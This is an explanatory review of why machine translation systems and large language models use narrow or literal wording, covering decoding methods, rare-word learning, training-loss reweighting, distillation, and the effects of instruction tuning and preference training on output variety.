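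Researchers could separate the effects of learning and decoding by translating the same training sentences with the same model, using plain sampling, and counting the distinct words again. Search would be responsible for any missing words that came back, and the model would not have learned to use the rest properly. Ott and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 300,000 training sentences with a different system. Sampling restored the frequencies of most words, so search caused most of the shift towards common words. Sampling did not fully restore extremely rare words.

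That exception matters because the 2019 loss was mostly among rare words. Ott and colleagues also found that a system trained on about a hundredth as much data underused words from the rarest group by nearly 1.5%, compared with 0.4% for the system trained on more data. Even in that group, the median word occurred 2,552 times in the larger data. Many of the words missing in 2019 had probably occurred only a few times in training, so poor learning may explain much of their loss. Search better explains the loss of fairly common alternatives, such as "además".

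### Large language models

Chatbots usually sample, so the findings about beam search do not apply to them directly. Search is also unsuitable for long, open-ended text. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), greedy decoding tends to fall into loops such as "I see I see", because each repetition makes the next one more probable. Holtzman and colleagues likewise found that seeking the most probable text is the wrong aim for open-ended writing.

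In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, Wu and Farnia (2026) ran the closest equivalent of the translation experiments. They used three families of base models with public training data (OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo). They took 20,000 openings of three to five subword units from the training data, had each model continue them, and compared the results with the real continuations. One of their measures, Distinct-2, reflects the number of different two-unit sequences as a share of all two-unit sequences in the text.

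| Text | OLMo | Pythia | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0.709 | 0.701 | 0.701 |
| Plain sampling | 0.558 | 0.564 | 0.570 |
| Top-p, with p = 0.9 | 0.516 | 0.525 | 0.526 |
| Greedy decoding | 0.276 | 0.266 | 0.284 |

Switching from greedy decoding to plain sampling, which draws every unit from the unchanged model distribution, closes about two thirds of the gap in variety between the output and the training data. The remaining third comes from the models themselves, which had not captured all the variety in their data. On Wu and Farnia's main measure, which reflects how much continuations differ in meaning, a quarter to a third of the gap also remains under plain sampling.

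The remaining gap shrinks when the model has more text to go on. When OLMo continued an opening of eight units with 16 more, plain sampling scored 5% below the training data on the measure of meaning, but only 1.5% below after an opening of 32 units. The gap grows as more texts are pooled, as expected if the models underuse rare continuations. Larger models with about seven billion parameters still had a substantial gap. In translation, by contrast, plain sampling matched or exceeded human variety. A source sentence limits what a translation can say, so a translation model has far fewer possibilities to learn.

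Variety within a single text behaves differently. In *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025) gave a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, the prompts for 2,000 human texts from 11 domains and had it write its own versions with 37 decoding settings. The table shows some of the MTLD scores, which are higher when a text goes longer before becoming repetitive.

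| Text | MTLD |
|---|---|
| Human | 94.6 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 28.2 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 38.5 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 70.2 |
| Plain sampling (temperature 1) | 121.4 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 684.8 |
| Top-p, with p = 0.5 | 28.8 |
| Top-p, with p = 0.9 | 69.8 |
| Top-p, with p = 0.95 | 83.7 |

When *p* was between 0.9 and 0.95, the range users commonly choose, this model varied its words less than people did. With plain sampling it varied them more, but probably not all of the extra variety was good. The plain-sampling texts were much harder to predict than the human ones, with an average perplexity of 38 against 14, and above a temperature of 1 the output turned into nonsense. The MTLD of 684.8 is therefore not evidence of a rich vocabulary.

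With plain sampling, Llama's text scored as more varied than human text, while text from OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo scored as less varied than the training data. The studies used different models and also measured variety at different levels. MTLD measures it over stretches within one text, while Wu and Farnia pooled thousands of continuations.

Temperature seems to matter less for chatbots that have had further training. In *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) had 13 models from five companies continue the first 500 words of English and Czech texts at temperatures of 0 and 1, and measured the average type-token ratio in windows of 100 words. Every model's lexical diversity was at least as high at temperature 1 as at 0, except DeepSeek's in Czech. But several models, notably some of Anthropic's, came close to human diversity at both temperatures. The base model davinci-002,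 however, tended to repeat whole sentences at temperature 0.

A chatbot at temperature 0 can write a varied text, because the most likely next word depends on what the text already contains and may well be a synonym that has not appeared yet. But it gives essentially the same answer each time it receives the same prompt, so a hundred answers contain hardly more distinct words than one. Sampling at temperature 1 avoids this repetition as far as the model's distribution allows. If a chatbot's answers still share the same few words at that setting, decoding cannot be the cause.

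## How does training data lead to narrow or literal wording?

Decoding can only choose among the words that training has made probable. Models learn rare words badly because the training data contains few examples of them and the usual training method gives those examples little weight. Literal wording comes largely from the human translations that systems learn from, which already follow the wording of their sources closely. Some systems learn from another system's translations, which are less varied and more literal than human ones.

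### Why models learn rare words badly

In *Token-level Adaptive Training for Neural Machine Translation*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained a Transformer on 1.25 million Chinese–English sentence pairs and ranked the English subword units by frequency. The table compares how much of the text each group of units makes up. The shares of the training text are calculated from the average frequencies.

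| Units, from common to rare | Average occurrences in training | Share of training text | Share of human test translations | Share of system's test translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 10,857 | 87.9% | 81.8% | 87.3% |
| Next 20% | 516 | 8.4% | 11.4% | 9.1% |
| Next 20% | 133 | 2.2% | 3.4% | 2.2% |
| Next 20% | 60 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Rarest 30% | 25 | 0.6% | 1.5% | 0.5% |

The translation system used the rarest 30% of units only a third as often as the human translators did. It used them at nearly the same rate as the training data, even though the test sentences needed a higher proportion of rare words.

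The training method helps to explain this. Training lowers the average loss over a sentence of K units,

loss = −(log p(*y*₁) + log p(*y*₂) + … + log p(*y*_K)) / K

where p(*y*₁) is the probability the model gave to the first unit the human wrote, and so on. Every unit of running text counts equally, so the rarest 30% of units supply only 0.6% of the terms. Suppose a change to the model raises the probability of every unit in the top tenth by 1% and cuts the probability of every unit in the rarest group by 60%. The average loss still falls, because the gain (0.879 × 0.010, or 0.009) is larger than the cost (0.006 × 0.92, or 0.006).

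Raunak, Dalmia and colleagues (2020), in *On Long-Tailed Phenomena in Neural Machine Translation*, describe how a model represents rare words differently from common ones. A model stores a vector, or list of numbers, for each unit in its vocabulary. To predict the next unit, it calculates another vector from the context and gives a high probability to units whose vectors match it well. Longer vectors match more strongly, and rare units tend to have shorter ones. In a small German–English system, the rank correlation between vector length and frequency was 0.43. Training also updates rare units at a different rate from common ones, so their vectors end up in another region, away from common words of similar meaning. Partly evening out the vector lengths after training raised BLEU in seven of nine language pairs, but by half a point at most, so length is probably a small part of the problem.

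Early neural systems used a limited list of whole words, because training with a longer list took too much computation. Splitting words into subword units solved this problem. But some units are much more frequent than others, as the table shows, and a rare word is at a disadvantage when it is split into several units. If its three units have probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, the word has a probability of 0.41, and beam search will rank it below a common single-unit synonym with a probability of 0.45.

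Systems that build words from smaller pieces sometimes start a rare name correctly and finish it wrongly. In *Understanding and Improving Lexical Choice in Non-Autoregressive Translation*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2020) found the place name "Newmarket" three times in a set of 20 million Chinese–English sentence pairs. When a system trained on that set translated the same three sentences, it wrote "Newmargot", "Newmarquette" and "Newmarquite".

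A smaller vocabulary of subword units makes the units' frequencies more even, but it also makes sentences longer and splits words that should stay whole. When Gu and colleagues enlarged the vocabulary by increasing the number of merges from 1,000 to 40,000, BLEU first rose and then fell. *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that a more uneven distribution did not harm performance in this way in models trained on a single language. It suggests, without testing the idea, that this is because BLEU penalizes every missing rare word, whereas the common words in language model benchmarks are mostly also common in the training text. If that is right, a language model can lose rare words without scoring lower on its benchmarks.

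### Testing what models know about rare words

Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues (2025), in *LongTail-Swap*, tested 16 small language models, half trained on 10 million words of English and half on 100 million. A larger model wrote pairs of sentences, each with a word from the training text, and the researchers swapped the two words. In their toy example, swapping "cat" and "boat" gives a boat that sleeps on the mat and a cat that sails on the sea. The small model passes if it gives the original sentences a higher probability than the swapped ones, so guessing would be right half the time.

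Accuracy fell steadily as words became rarer. From common to rare words, it dropped by about 21 percentage points in the models trained on 10 million words and by 16 in those trained on 100 million. These averages include tests of word endings and grammatical agreement. On the test of meaning alone, the drops were 32 and 29 points.

When words had the same count, models trained on the larger text learned them better, on average, than models of the same size trained on the smaller text. A model can probably learn more from each example when it has learned more of the surrounding language. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) reports that language models learn rare units substantially later in training than common ones. Rare words would therefore be the first that a model fails to learn in a short training run.

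Recognising a correct use of a rare word is easier than producing the word unprompted, so these results don't show how often the models would write such words.

### Changing the training loss

If the averaged loss is part of the problem, giving rare units more weight in it should help. Gu and colleagues began with an existing scheme that lowers the weight of common units. BLEU rose by 0.29 on validation sentences with many rare units but fell by 0.68 on those with mostly common ones, so overall quality got worse. They then kept the weight of every unit at 1 or more:

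weight = A × e^(−T × count) + 1

where the count is the unit's frequency in training divided by the median frequency, and A and T are settings. The commonest units have a weight close to 1, and the rarest a weight of up to about 2.7. They trained the system normally first and then continued with these weights.

The new weights raised BLEU by 1.55 on the third of the Chinese–English test sentences with the rarest units and did not lower it on the rest. The translations also became more varied. TTR rose from 0.053 to 0.059 (human translations scored 0.068), and MTLD rose from 59.1 to 62.2 (human translations scored 69.2). This closed about 40% of the gap in TTR and 31% of the gap in MTLD. All the systems used the same beam search, so the gains came from training alone.

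Rarer words can carry meaning that common ones lose. The ordinary system translated the Chinese for "coalmines" as "mines". In the training data, "mine" occurs 1,155 times and "coalmine" 43 times. The system trained with larger weights on rarer tokens wrote "coalmines". But some rare tokens are only errors in the data, so Gu and colleagues also tried weights that fall again for the very rarest. These weights gave the best BLEU for Chinese–English, where the training data were noisy.

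Word frequency is also an imperfect guide to difficulty. *Bilingual Mutual Information Based Adaptive Training for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) gives the example of "bearings" and "pleasing", which are equally common in one training set, although "bearings" corresponds much more regularly to one Chinese word. The paper weights words by how strongly they are linked to the source text instead of by frequency, which also improved both quality and lexical diversity.

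Raunak and colleagues tried focal loss, a method from image recognition that concentrates training on low-confidence predictions. This should favour rare words, but it lowered BLEU in seven of nine language pairs. When they instead reduced the penalty on low-confidence predictions, BLEU rose in all nine pairs and accuracy on rare words improved.

Their explanation is that beam search needs some uncertainty. About 40% of the units in its final translations had a probability below 0.75, and pushing the model towards certainty leaves fewer alternatives to explore. However, their method improved translations of sentences with common words as well as those with rare ones. In German–English validation sentences, BLEU rose by 0.4 for the third with the most common words, 1.0 for the middle third and 0.8 for the third with the rarest.

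### Learning from translated text

Systems are more likely to follow the source so closely because of the human reference translations than because of rare-word learning, which explains little of this behavior. The references contain translationese themselves, as *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (2020) points out.

When a translation keeps the order and structure of the source, the next word is easy to predict from the source, and the model learns to rely on that. Freer translations are harder to predict because each departs from its source in its own way. This may be why the single most likely translation, which beam search favours, is often a literal one.

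The source text's influence on a translation is hard to remove. *BLEU might be Guilty* asked linguists to paraphrase 100 reference translations, and they made only minor changes. It then asked them to write without looking at the original and, if possible, to begin at a different point.

*Translationese as a Language in "Multilingual" NMT* (2019) provides better evidence that systems learn the style from their data. The study used a classifier to sort training pairs by whether the target side looked like original writing or a translation, then trained one model on both groups with a way to select either style. Selecting a style controlled how much translationese the model produced. Because the same model produced both styles, it must have learned the difference from the training examples. When the more original style was selected, BLEU was a poor guide to quality as judged by people, because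 the references were translations.

Developers have had little reason to avoid training on translated target text. According to *The Effect of Translationese in Machine Translation Test Sets* (2019), earlier work found that systems perform better when they learn from original sources and translated targets than from translated sources and original targets.

### Learning from another system's translations

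Sequence-level distillation trains one system, the student, on the translations of another, the teacher. According to *KD4MT*, a survey by de Gibert, Attieh and colleagues (2026), the teacher translates the source side of the training data, usually with beam search, and its translations replace the human ones. The variety lost in the teacher's decoding is therefore also missing from the student's training data. The method is best known for producing small, fast systems, but teacher and student were the same size in almost half of the survey's 105 papers.

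Distillation is especially useful for non-autoregressive systems, which save time by writing all the words of a translation at once. "Thank you" can be translated into German as "Danke schön" or "Vielen Dank", and a system that picks each word independently might write "Vielen schön". *Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation* (2017) recommends distilled data because it removes this variety. A teacher will translate the phrase the same way every time.

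Xu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *How Does Distilled Data Complexity Impact the Quality and Confidence*, measured how distillation changed German–English training data. The average entropy of the English words that correspond to each German word fell from 0.36 in the human translations to 0.18 in the teacher model's. A score for how closely the English follows the German word order rose from 0.46 to 0.55. Distillation made the data narrower and more literal, but the two student models trained on it gained 1.6 and 3.0 BLEU points.

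Ding and colleagues measured how many rare words appear in the student models' own translations. Each row of the table compares a student trained on human translations with the same student trained on distilled ones.

| Student | Rare words, human data | Rare words, distilled data | BLEU, human data | BLEU, distilled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-autoregressive, English–German | 10.3% | 7.6% | 24.6 | 27.0 |
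| Non-autoregressive, Chinese–English | 6.7% | 4.2% | 22.6 | 24.2 |
| Non-autoregressive, Japanese–English | 9.4% | 6.9% | 27.8 | 28.9 |
| Ordinary Transformer, English–German | 9.2% | 7.8% | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Small Transformer, English–German | 10.7% | 7.1% | 21.6 | 23.5 |

The share of rare words fell by 15% to 37% while BLEU rose every time, so a developer who looks only at BLEU will see an improvement. The improvement is partly real, since the error rate in word choice fell from 34% to 30% after distillation in 50 Chinese–English sentences checked by hand. But accuracy on rare words dropped from 72.5% to 68.4% in the ordinary Transformer. A stronger teacher made the non-autoregressive students better at common words and worse at rare ones.

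Ding and colleagues avoided much of the loss by giving the non-autoregressive students information about word choice in the human translations during the first half of training. The share of rare words recovered to 9.8%, 6.1% and 8.5%, BLEU rose by a further 0.7 to 1.0 points, and the error rate in the Chinese–English sample fell to 28%. *Rejuvenating Low-Frequency Words* (2021) reports that related methods, which return the original data to training, produced relative increases of 18% and 26% in rare words.

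### Literal wording in large language models

Large language models often translate literally, even though they are trained on vast amounts of text that people wrote directly in the target language, which should teach them natural wording. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *Lost in Literalism*. They translated 200 English documents into Chinese and 100 German documents into English, drawn from news sites, scientific papers, Wikipedia and the question site Quora. They ran each document through nine setups. Three were smaller open models (two versions of ALMA, which specialises in translation, and Mistral-7B), and the other six were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with three prompts each.

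Three expert translators marked every unnatural passage in the resulting 2,700 translations. Li and colleagues counted a translation as notably unnatural if such passages made up more than 20% of it. On average, 45.0% of the Chinese translations and 51.1% of the English ones were notably unnatural. The Chinese figures ranged from 36% for the larger ALMA model to 76% for Mistral.

Most of the marked errors were in sentence structure. The Chinese translations had about 3,549 of these and 1,690 unnatural phrases, while the English translations had 1,655 and 312, respectively. In a typical phrase error, a model translated the German "mehr Lebensqualität zu gewinnen" as "gain more quality of life" instead of "improve the quality of life".

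Asking for a natural style did not reliably help. The average share of unnatural text in the Chinese translations fell from 20% to 17% with GPT-4 but rose from 22% to 23% with GPT-3.5. Asking the model to polish its own finished translation helped more consistently. GPT-4's share fell to 14% in Chinese, but only from 21% to 19% in English. Both prompts had the same style requirements, so Li and colleagues concluded that the models can write more naturally than they do when asked to "translate".

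More recent models behave similarly. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot, 2026) scored translations from English into 54 languages and regional varieties on an automatic index from 0 (free) to 1 (literal). Human translators scored 0.582, two older neural systems with beam search 0.615 and 0.619, and Google's Gemma 4 31B 0.594. When the language models revised their own translations, later drafts were generally freer. The fifth drafts of the Gemma models scored about 0.53, well below the human score. The models produced fewer fifth drafts than first drafts, so the drafts do not all cover the same sentences.

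Li and colleagues suspected that the unnatural wording came from the example translations in the tuning data, which for ALMA are mostly from the test sets of earlier translation competitions. The three experts checked a sample of 500 examples. Unnatural passages made up more than 20% of the text in 40.4% of the English–Chinese examples and 34.2% of the German–English ones. The models' translations were not much worse, although it is hard to compare single sentences with whole documents using the same 20% threshold.

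To test this, they tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on three versions of 31,621 sentence pairs. One kept the original references, one replaced them with GPT-4's direct translations, and one had GPT-4 polish the originals. They measured naturalness with perplexity, which is low when a language model can easily predict the text. They had first confirmed that translations with more unnatural passages tended to have higher perplexity. The table shows Llama's results on single sentences and the experts' average ranking of the three versions, where 1 is best.

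| Tuning data | Perplexity, English–Chinese | Perplexity, German–English | Expert rank, English–Chinese | Expert rank, German–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original references | 103.3 | 84.2 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4's direct translations | 104.9 | 88.1 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Polished references | 90.0 | 72.7 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

Polished references made the output more natural by both standards, and Qwen's perplexity fell by similar amounts. Tuning on GPT-4's direct translations barely helped, which suggests the gain came from the polishing and not simply from learning from a stronger model. Quality did not suffer, as an automatic score that compares a translation with its source rose from 80.0 to 81.8 for Llama's Chinese and from 80.5 to 81.0 for its English. Tuning on polished references also lowered perplexity more than having GPT-4 polish the output of a model tuned on the original references.

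The method worked for translation from English into four more languages. Perplexity fell from 27.0 to 24.9 in Icelandic, 59.9 to 50.9 in Czech, 56.5 to 44.0 in German and 42.8 to 35.9 in Russian, and the quality score rose in all four.

Li and colleagues also tried ranking the original references by perplexity and dropping the least natural ones before tuning. Dropping 20% improved both naturalness and quality. Naturalness kept improving up to 40%, but beyond that both got worse, presumably because too few examples remained.

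These experiments show that more natural references lead to more natural translations, but not that tuning makes a model more literal than it was before, because none of them includes the untuned model. *The Fine-Tuning Paradox* (Stap, Hasler and colleagues, 2024) compared a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model before and after tuning on human translations. After tuning, its translations of idioms were as literal as before or less so.

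The two results are compatible. Stap and colleagues tested only idioms, while most of the errors in Li and colleagues' study concerned sentence structure. An early LLaMA model also had more to learn about translation, and even rather literal human references may have been better than its own first attempts.

Tuning did narrow the models' range of formality. With five examples to imitate, the untuned 7-billion-parameter LLaMA used the right informal German forms 98% of the time. After tuning on 18,000 translations, that fell to 86%, probably because those translations were mostly formal news.

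None of this shows whether polished references give a model a larger vocabulary. Li and colleagues reported that lexical density rose from 0.509 to 0.522 in Llama's Chinese documents. But lexical density is the share of all words that are nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs, counting repeated words each time.

Filtering and polishing the training data might even shrink the vocabulary. Common words are easier to predict than rare ones, so filtering by perplexity may remove good references along with unnatural ones. Polishing also replaces the wording of many translators with the habits of one model. Marmonier and colleagues found that language models rewrote 87% to 99% of the human drafts they were asked to edit. The models were slightly more likely to change the freer drafts, whereas human editors were slightly more likely to change the literal ones. Counting the distinct words in all the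 translations from Li and colleagues' three tuned versions would show whether the more natural model is also more repetitive.

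## What do instruction tuning and preference training do to word choice?

Tuning a model for chat makes its answers more alike. Much of this loss of variety often occurs during instruction tuning, before preference training begins. Preference training can then turn a slight tendency to use one word into near-exclusive use of it. However, most studies measure the variety of whole answers, and word choice can stay varied even as answers become more alike.

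Instruction tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, so a model does best by using words in the same proportions as its example answers. If the examples use "important" nine times in ten where "significant" and "notable" would also fit, a perfectly tuned model will do the same. Examples with a narrow range of wording therefore produce a model with a narrow range, as distilled data does in translation. Preference training pushes the model towards whatever scores highest instead of matching proportions.

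### How a mild preference becomes a habit

Let p₀(*y*) be the probability that the starting model gives to an output *y*, and r(*y*) the reward for that output. Preference training looks for new probabilities p(*y*) that earn a high average reward without moving far from the starting model. It maximizes

J = Σ p(*y*) r(*y*) − β Σ p(*y*) log(p(*y*) / p₀(*y*))

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the model has not changed and grows as the model moves away from its original state. β sets the size of the penalty for this change.

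The two sums combine into one, a step that the RLHF Book's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* also uses. Since r(*y*) equals β log exp(r(*y*)/β),

J = −β Σ p(*y*) log(p(*y*) / (p₀(*y*) exp(r(*y*)/β)))

Let Z be the total of p₀(*y*) exp(r(*y*)/β) over all outputs. Dividing by Z gives a proper set of probabilities,

p\*(*y*) = p₀(*y*) exp(r(*y*)/β) / Z

and the objective becomes

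J = β log Z − β Σ p(*y*) log(p(*y*) / p\*(*y*))

The first term does not depend on the new model. The sum in the second term is again a KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when p equals p\*. The best possible model is therefore p\*, which multiplies each output's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

Suppose a model chooses among three synonyms. The table uses invented probabilities and rewards, and shows the optimum for three values of β.

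| Word | Starting probability | Reward | β = 1 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| important | 0.50 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.996 |
| significant | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.004 |
| notable | 0.20 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.00002 |

At β = 0.25, the three factors are e⁴, e² and e⁰, or about 54.6, 7.4 and 1. Multiplying them by the starting probabilities gives 27.3, 2.2 and 0.2, and dividing by the total of 29.7 gives the shares in the table. The entropy falls from 1.49 bits to 0.44.

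These rewards correspond to mild preferences. Developers usually fit a reward model so that the odds of a rater preferring one output to another are the exponential of the difference in reward. A gap of 0.5 then means raters choose "important" over "significant" 62% of the time, and a gap of 1 means they choose "important" over "notable" 73% of the time. But a model trained to the optimum at β = 0.25 writes "important" 92% of the time.

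Preference training can also promote a rare word. When the rewards are reversed, "notable" rises from 20% to 80% and "important" falls to 4%. Preference training could therefore both remove ordinary words and create overused ones.

In practice, the reward is given for a whole text, and a single word usually changes it very little. The example applies to words only if a word affects the reward in much the same way wherever it appears. If raters do not care which synonym a text uses, the factors are equal and the synonyms keep their starting proportions.

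### Is collapse built into the objective?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that a model can lose its variety even if training works perfectly, because the optimum itself is narrow. "Mode collapse" means that a model concentrates on one or a few outputs although others are just as good or nearly so. Their argument, presented at a 2026 conference, starts from the ratio between two outputs under p\*:

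log(p\*(*y*₁) / p\*(*y*₂)) = log(p₀(*y*₁) / p₀(*y*₂)) + (r(*y*₁) − r(*y*₂)) / β

If the starting model gives both outputs the same probability, only the last term matters. With β = 0.001, which they describe as common, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-reward output about 10⁴³ times as probable as the other.

If the rewards are equal, the last term disappears and the old ratio remains, whatever the value of β. This often happens when a program gives every correct answer a reward of 1 and every wrong one a reward of 0. A correct answer that was rare in the starting model stays rare compared with other correct answers. To become as likely as a more common correct answer, it would need a reward advantage of β times the logarithm of the old ratio. In the synonym example with β = 0.25, "notable" would need 0.23 more reward than "important".

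The argument holds only if training reaches the optimum and either the penalty is weak compared with the differences in reward or the starting model already strongly favours one of the good outputs. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, reports β = 0.1 for the preference training of two public models, Zephyr and Tülu 3. At that setting, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better output only 2.7 times more probable. Alternatives can also survive "collapse". *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that when there are finitely many outputs and the starting model gives each some probability, the optimum does too.

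*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes mode collapse to maximizing average reward, and argues that the KL penalty only resists it. The formula supports this, because as β approaches zero only the outputs with the highest reward remain. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers models that cannot reach p\* exactly. It predicts qualitatively that when outputs are simply right or wrong and β is small, such a model may do better by memorizing a few right outputs than by imitating the whole range imperfectly.

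Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested the effect of one-sided training using multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions on which cultures differ, such as whether to favour the individual or the group. Models tuned towards one side soon chose it on nearly all new questions, including those on topics absent from the training data. Instruction tuning and two kinds of preference training all had this effect. The models also became worse at arguing the other side when told to, especially when trained with weaker penalties. The experiment tested values rather than word choice, but it shows that training on a consistent preference can change a model's responses well beyond the training examples.

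### Which training stage loses the variety

Early work attributed the loss of variety to preference training. Kirk and colleagues found in 2024 that this training reduces variety both among answers to the same prompt and among answers to different prompts, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026). Newer studies can look more closely because some developers now publish a copy of the model after each training stage.

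Karouzos and colleagues studied two versions of Olmo 3, a model with seven billion parameters. The Think version reasons at length before answering, and the Instruct version answers directly. For each prompt in 15 tasks, they drew 16 answers and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

Liu sampled ten answers to each of 200 factual questions and grouped answers that shared enough two-letter sequences. More groups meant more varied answers. Both studies looked at a stage of direct preference optimization (DPO), a kind of preference training that needs no separate reward model, and a final stage of reinforcement learning that rewards checkable results.

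| Model | Measure of variety | Base model | After instruction tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think | Differences in meaning, base = 100 | 100 | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | Differences in meaning, base = 100 | 100 | 62 | 39 | 34 |
| Mistral and Zephyr | Groups among ten answers | 9.28 | 8.63 | 8.01 | No such stage |
| Llama 3.1 and Tülu 3 | Groups among ten answers | 9.46 | 9.02 | Not reported separately | 9.31 |

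Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data determine when a model loses variety. Think was instruction-tuned on examples from two other models, and its variety fell by 62% at that stage. Instruct started from the narrowed Think model, and instruction tuning on a broader set of examples recovered about 40% of the loss. DPO then reduced variety more in Instruct, which had more left to lose. Both versions ended at about a third of the base model's variety, so the broader examples delayed the loss but did not prevent it.

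Some of that loss is desirable because it comes from wrong answers disappearing. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from a loss of variety among the right answers. Loss among right answers explained 83% of the fall in variety on a test of following instructions, but less than 10% on one set of programming problems. For stories, where no answer is wrong, variety fell by 63%. An AI judge still preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

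Karouzos and colleagues also examined models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, with no KL penalty. These models kept 93% of the base model's variety, which seems to contradict the theory, since without a penalty the optimum puts all probability on the highest-scoring outputs. But they solved only 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think, so their training had probably stopped far from the optimum. The checks also gave many different correct answers the same reward.

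Liu instead calls DPO the main cause. The evidence is that the share of questions on which all ten answers fell into one group rose from 0% to 1.5% after instruction tuning and to 4% after DPO. But the average number of groups fell by about the same amount at both stages, and in Tülu 3 it recovered in the later stages. These results support only the claim that DPO increases complete agreement among answers in some models.

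The best-known result from the same study compares a base and a tuned version of Qwen3-14B. The base model's ten answers formed 9.26 groups on average, and the tuned model's formed 3.58. This comparison covers tuning as a whole, so it does not separate the effects of the individual stages. The short answers also exaggerate the difference. When Liu let the tuned model write up to 40 subword units on 50 of the questions, its answers formed 3.02 groups, but with up to 200 they formed 8.30. Longer texts are less likely to share most of their letter sequences, even if they say the same thing.

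In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) drew 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests, using two sizes each of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3. The answers were already very similar right after instruction tuning. Later training stages made them only slightly more alike, and the requests with the most uniform answers were largely the same at every stage.

They then asked whether instruction tuning creates the agreement or reveals it. They tuned a Llama base model on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none about the five test topics. The tuned model still had a clear favourite image for four of the five, such as a river for time. Next they added one new metaphor per topic. When it used the model's existing favourite image, 48% to 92% of later metaphors used that image too. When it used food ("Time is a sandwich"), the image did not spread to later metaphors.

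Fortier and colleagues conclude that tuning amplifies agreement but cannot introduce it, though their follow-up weakens the second half of that claim. Five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor in a set of about a thousand examples were enough to teach it to the model. Commercial tuning sets contain millions of examples and could easily repeat an odd phrase that often.

The base models could also produce the favourites. When a prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help", 87% of the Llama base model's metaphors for time described it as a river, and 85% of Olmo 3's described it as a thief. A plain prompt produced much more varied metaphors. This helps to explain why Liu found a very varied base model while Fortier and colleagues found hidden agreement in one, since a base model can write in many ways depending on the prompt.

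Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, show the same thing with random choices. They asked models for items such as a digit or an even number, using 100 different openings for each of 15 tasks. In base models, the most likely numbers depended on the opening. After instruction tuning, every opening gave nearly the same proportions, close to those that one opening had produced in the base model. Preference training then moved more probability onto the numbers that were already most common. The formula for p\* predicts this second step if rewards differ little, because the starting model's most likely choices remain the most likely, but the experiment did not measure the rewards.

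Instruction tuning thus seems to select one of the base model's tendencies, and preference training often strengthens it. The evidence is narrower than four studies would usually provide, because all of them rely at least partly on versions of Olmo or Tülu.

### Do words narrow along with answers?

Answers can become more alike in meaning while their wording becomes more varied. In a story task, Karouzos and colleagues found that variety in meaning fell from 0.54 in the base model to 0.20 in the Think model, while a score for variety in word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80. They describe the collapse as "semantic, not lexical".

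That conclusion may be too strong. They ran every model at a temperature of 0.6, although the developers recommend 1.0 for the base model. The earlier decoding experiments showed that base models repeat themselves at low temperatures, which would lower the base model's score. Part of the apparent gain in varied wording may therefore come from the tuned models no longer repeating themselves. The final reinforcement learning stage also lowered the word-sequence score on nearly all tasks. Fortier and colleagues worked at a temperature of 1 and found that answers became more alike in both wording and meaning, but they only began measuring after instruction tuning, so they had no figure for the base model.

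The two results for Tülu 3 with eight billion parameters show how much the measure matters. Fortier and colleagues compared its answers by meaning and found them strikingly alike, while Liu compared them by letters and found more than nine groups for every ten answers. The two studies also used different questions, but Tülu 3 probably gives similar answers in different words. Liu found this pattern in the tuned Qwen model, whose answers to 322 of 790 questions differed in wording but fell into a single group by meaning.

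Liu also measured the average entropy of the next subword unit, which bears more directly on word choice. It was 1.175 nats in the base model, 1.055 after instruction tuning and 0.776 after DPO. Instruction tuning thus reduced entropy by about 10%, and DPO reduced what remained by about a quarter. A model with lower entropy at each step will produce less varied continuations from the same beginning. It does not necessarily use fewer different words overall, because the most likely word can differ from one context to the next.

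*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) compares the explanations that base and instruction-tuned versions of several models write for their answers to test questions. Tuning had mixed effects on lexical diversity within an explanation, but diversity across explanations fell for every model on every test. The paper measures diversity across explanations as 1 minus self-BLEU, a BLEU score that compares each text with the others in the set. The largest fall was from 0.813 to 0.626, for Mistral on school science questions. This is the best evidence that tuning itself contributes to the familiar pattern in which individual texts are varied but the collection is repetitive. However, shared phrases can lower the score as well as shared words, so it does not measure vocabulary alone.

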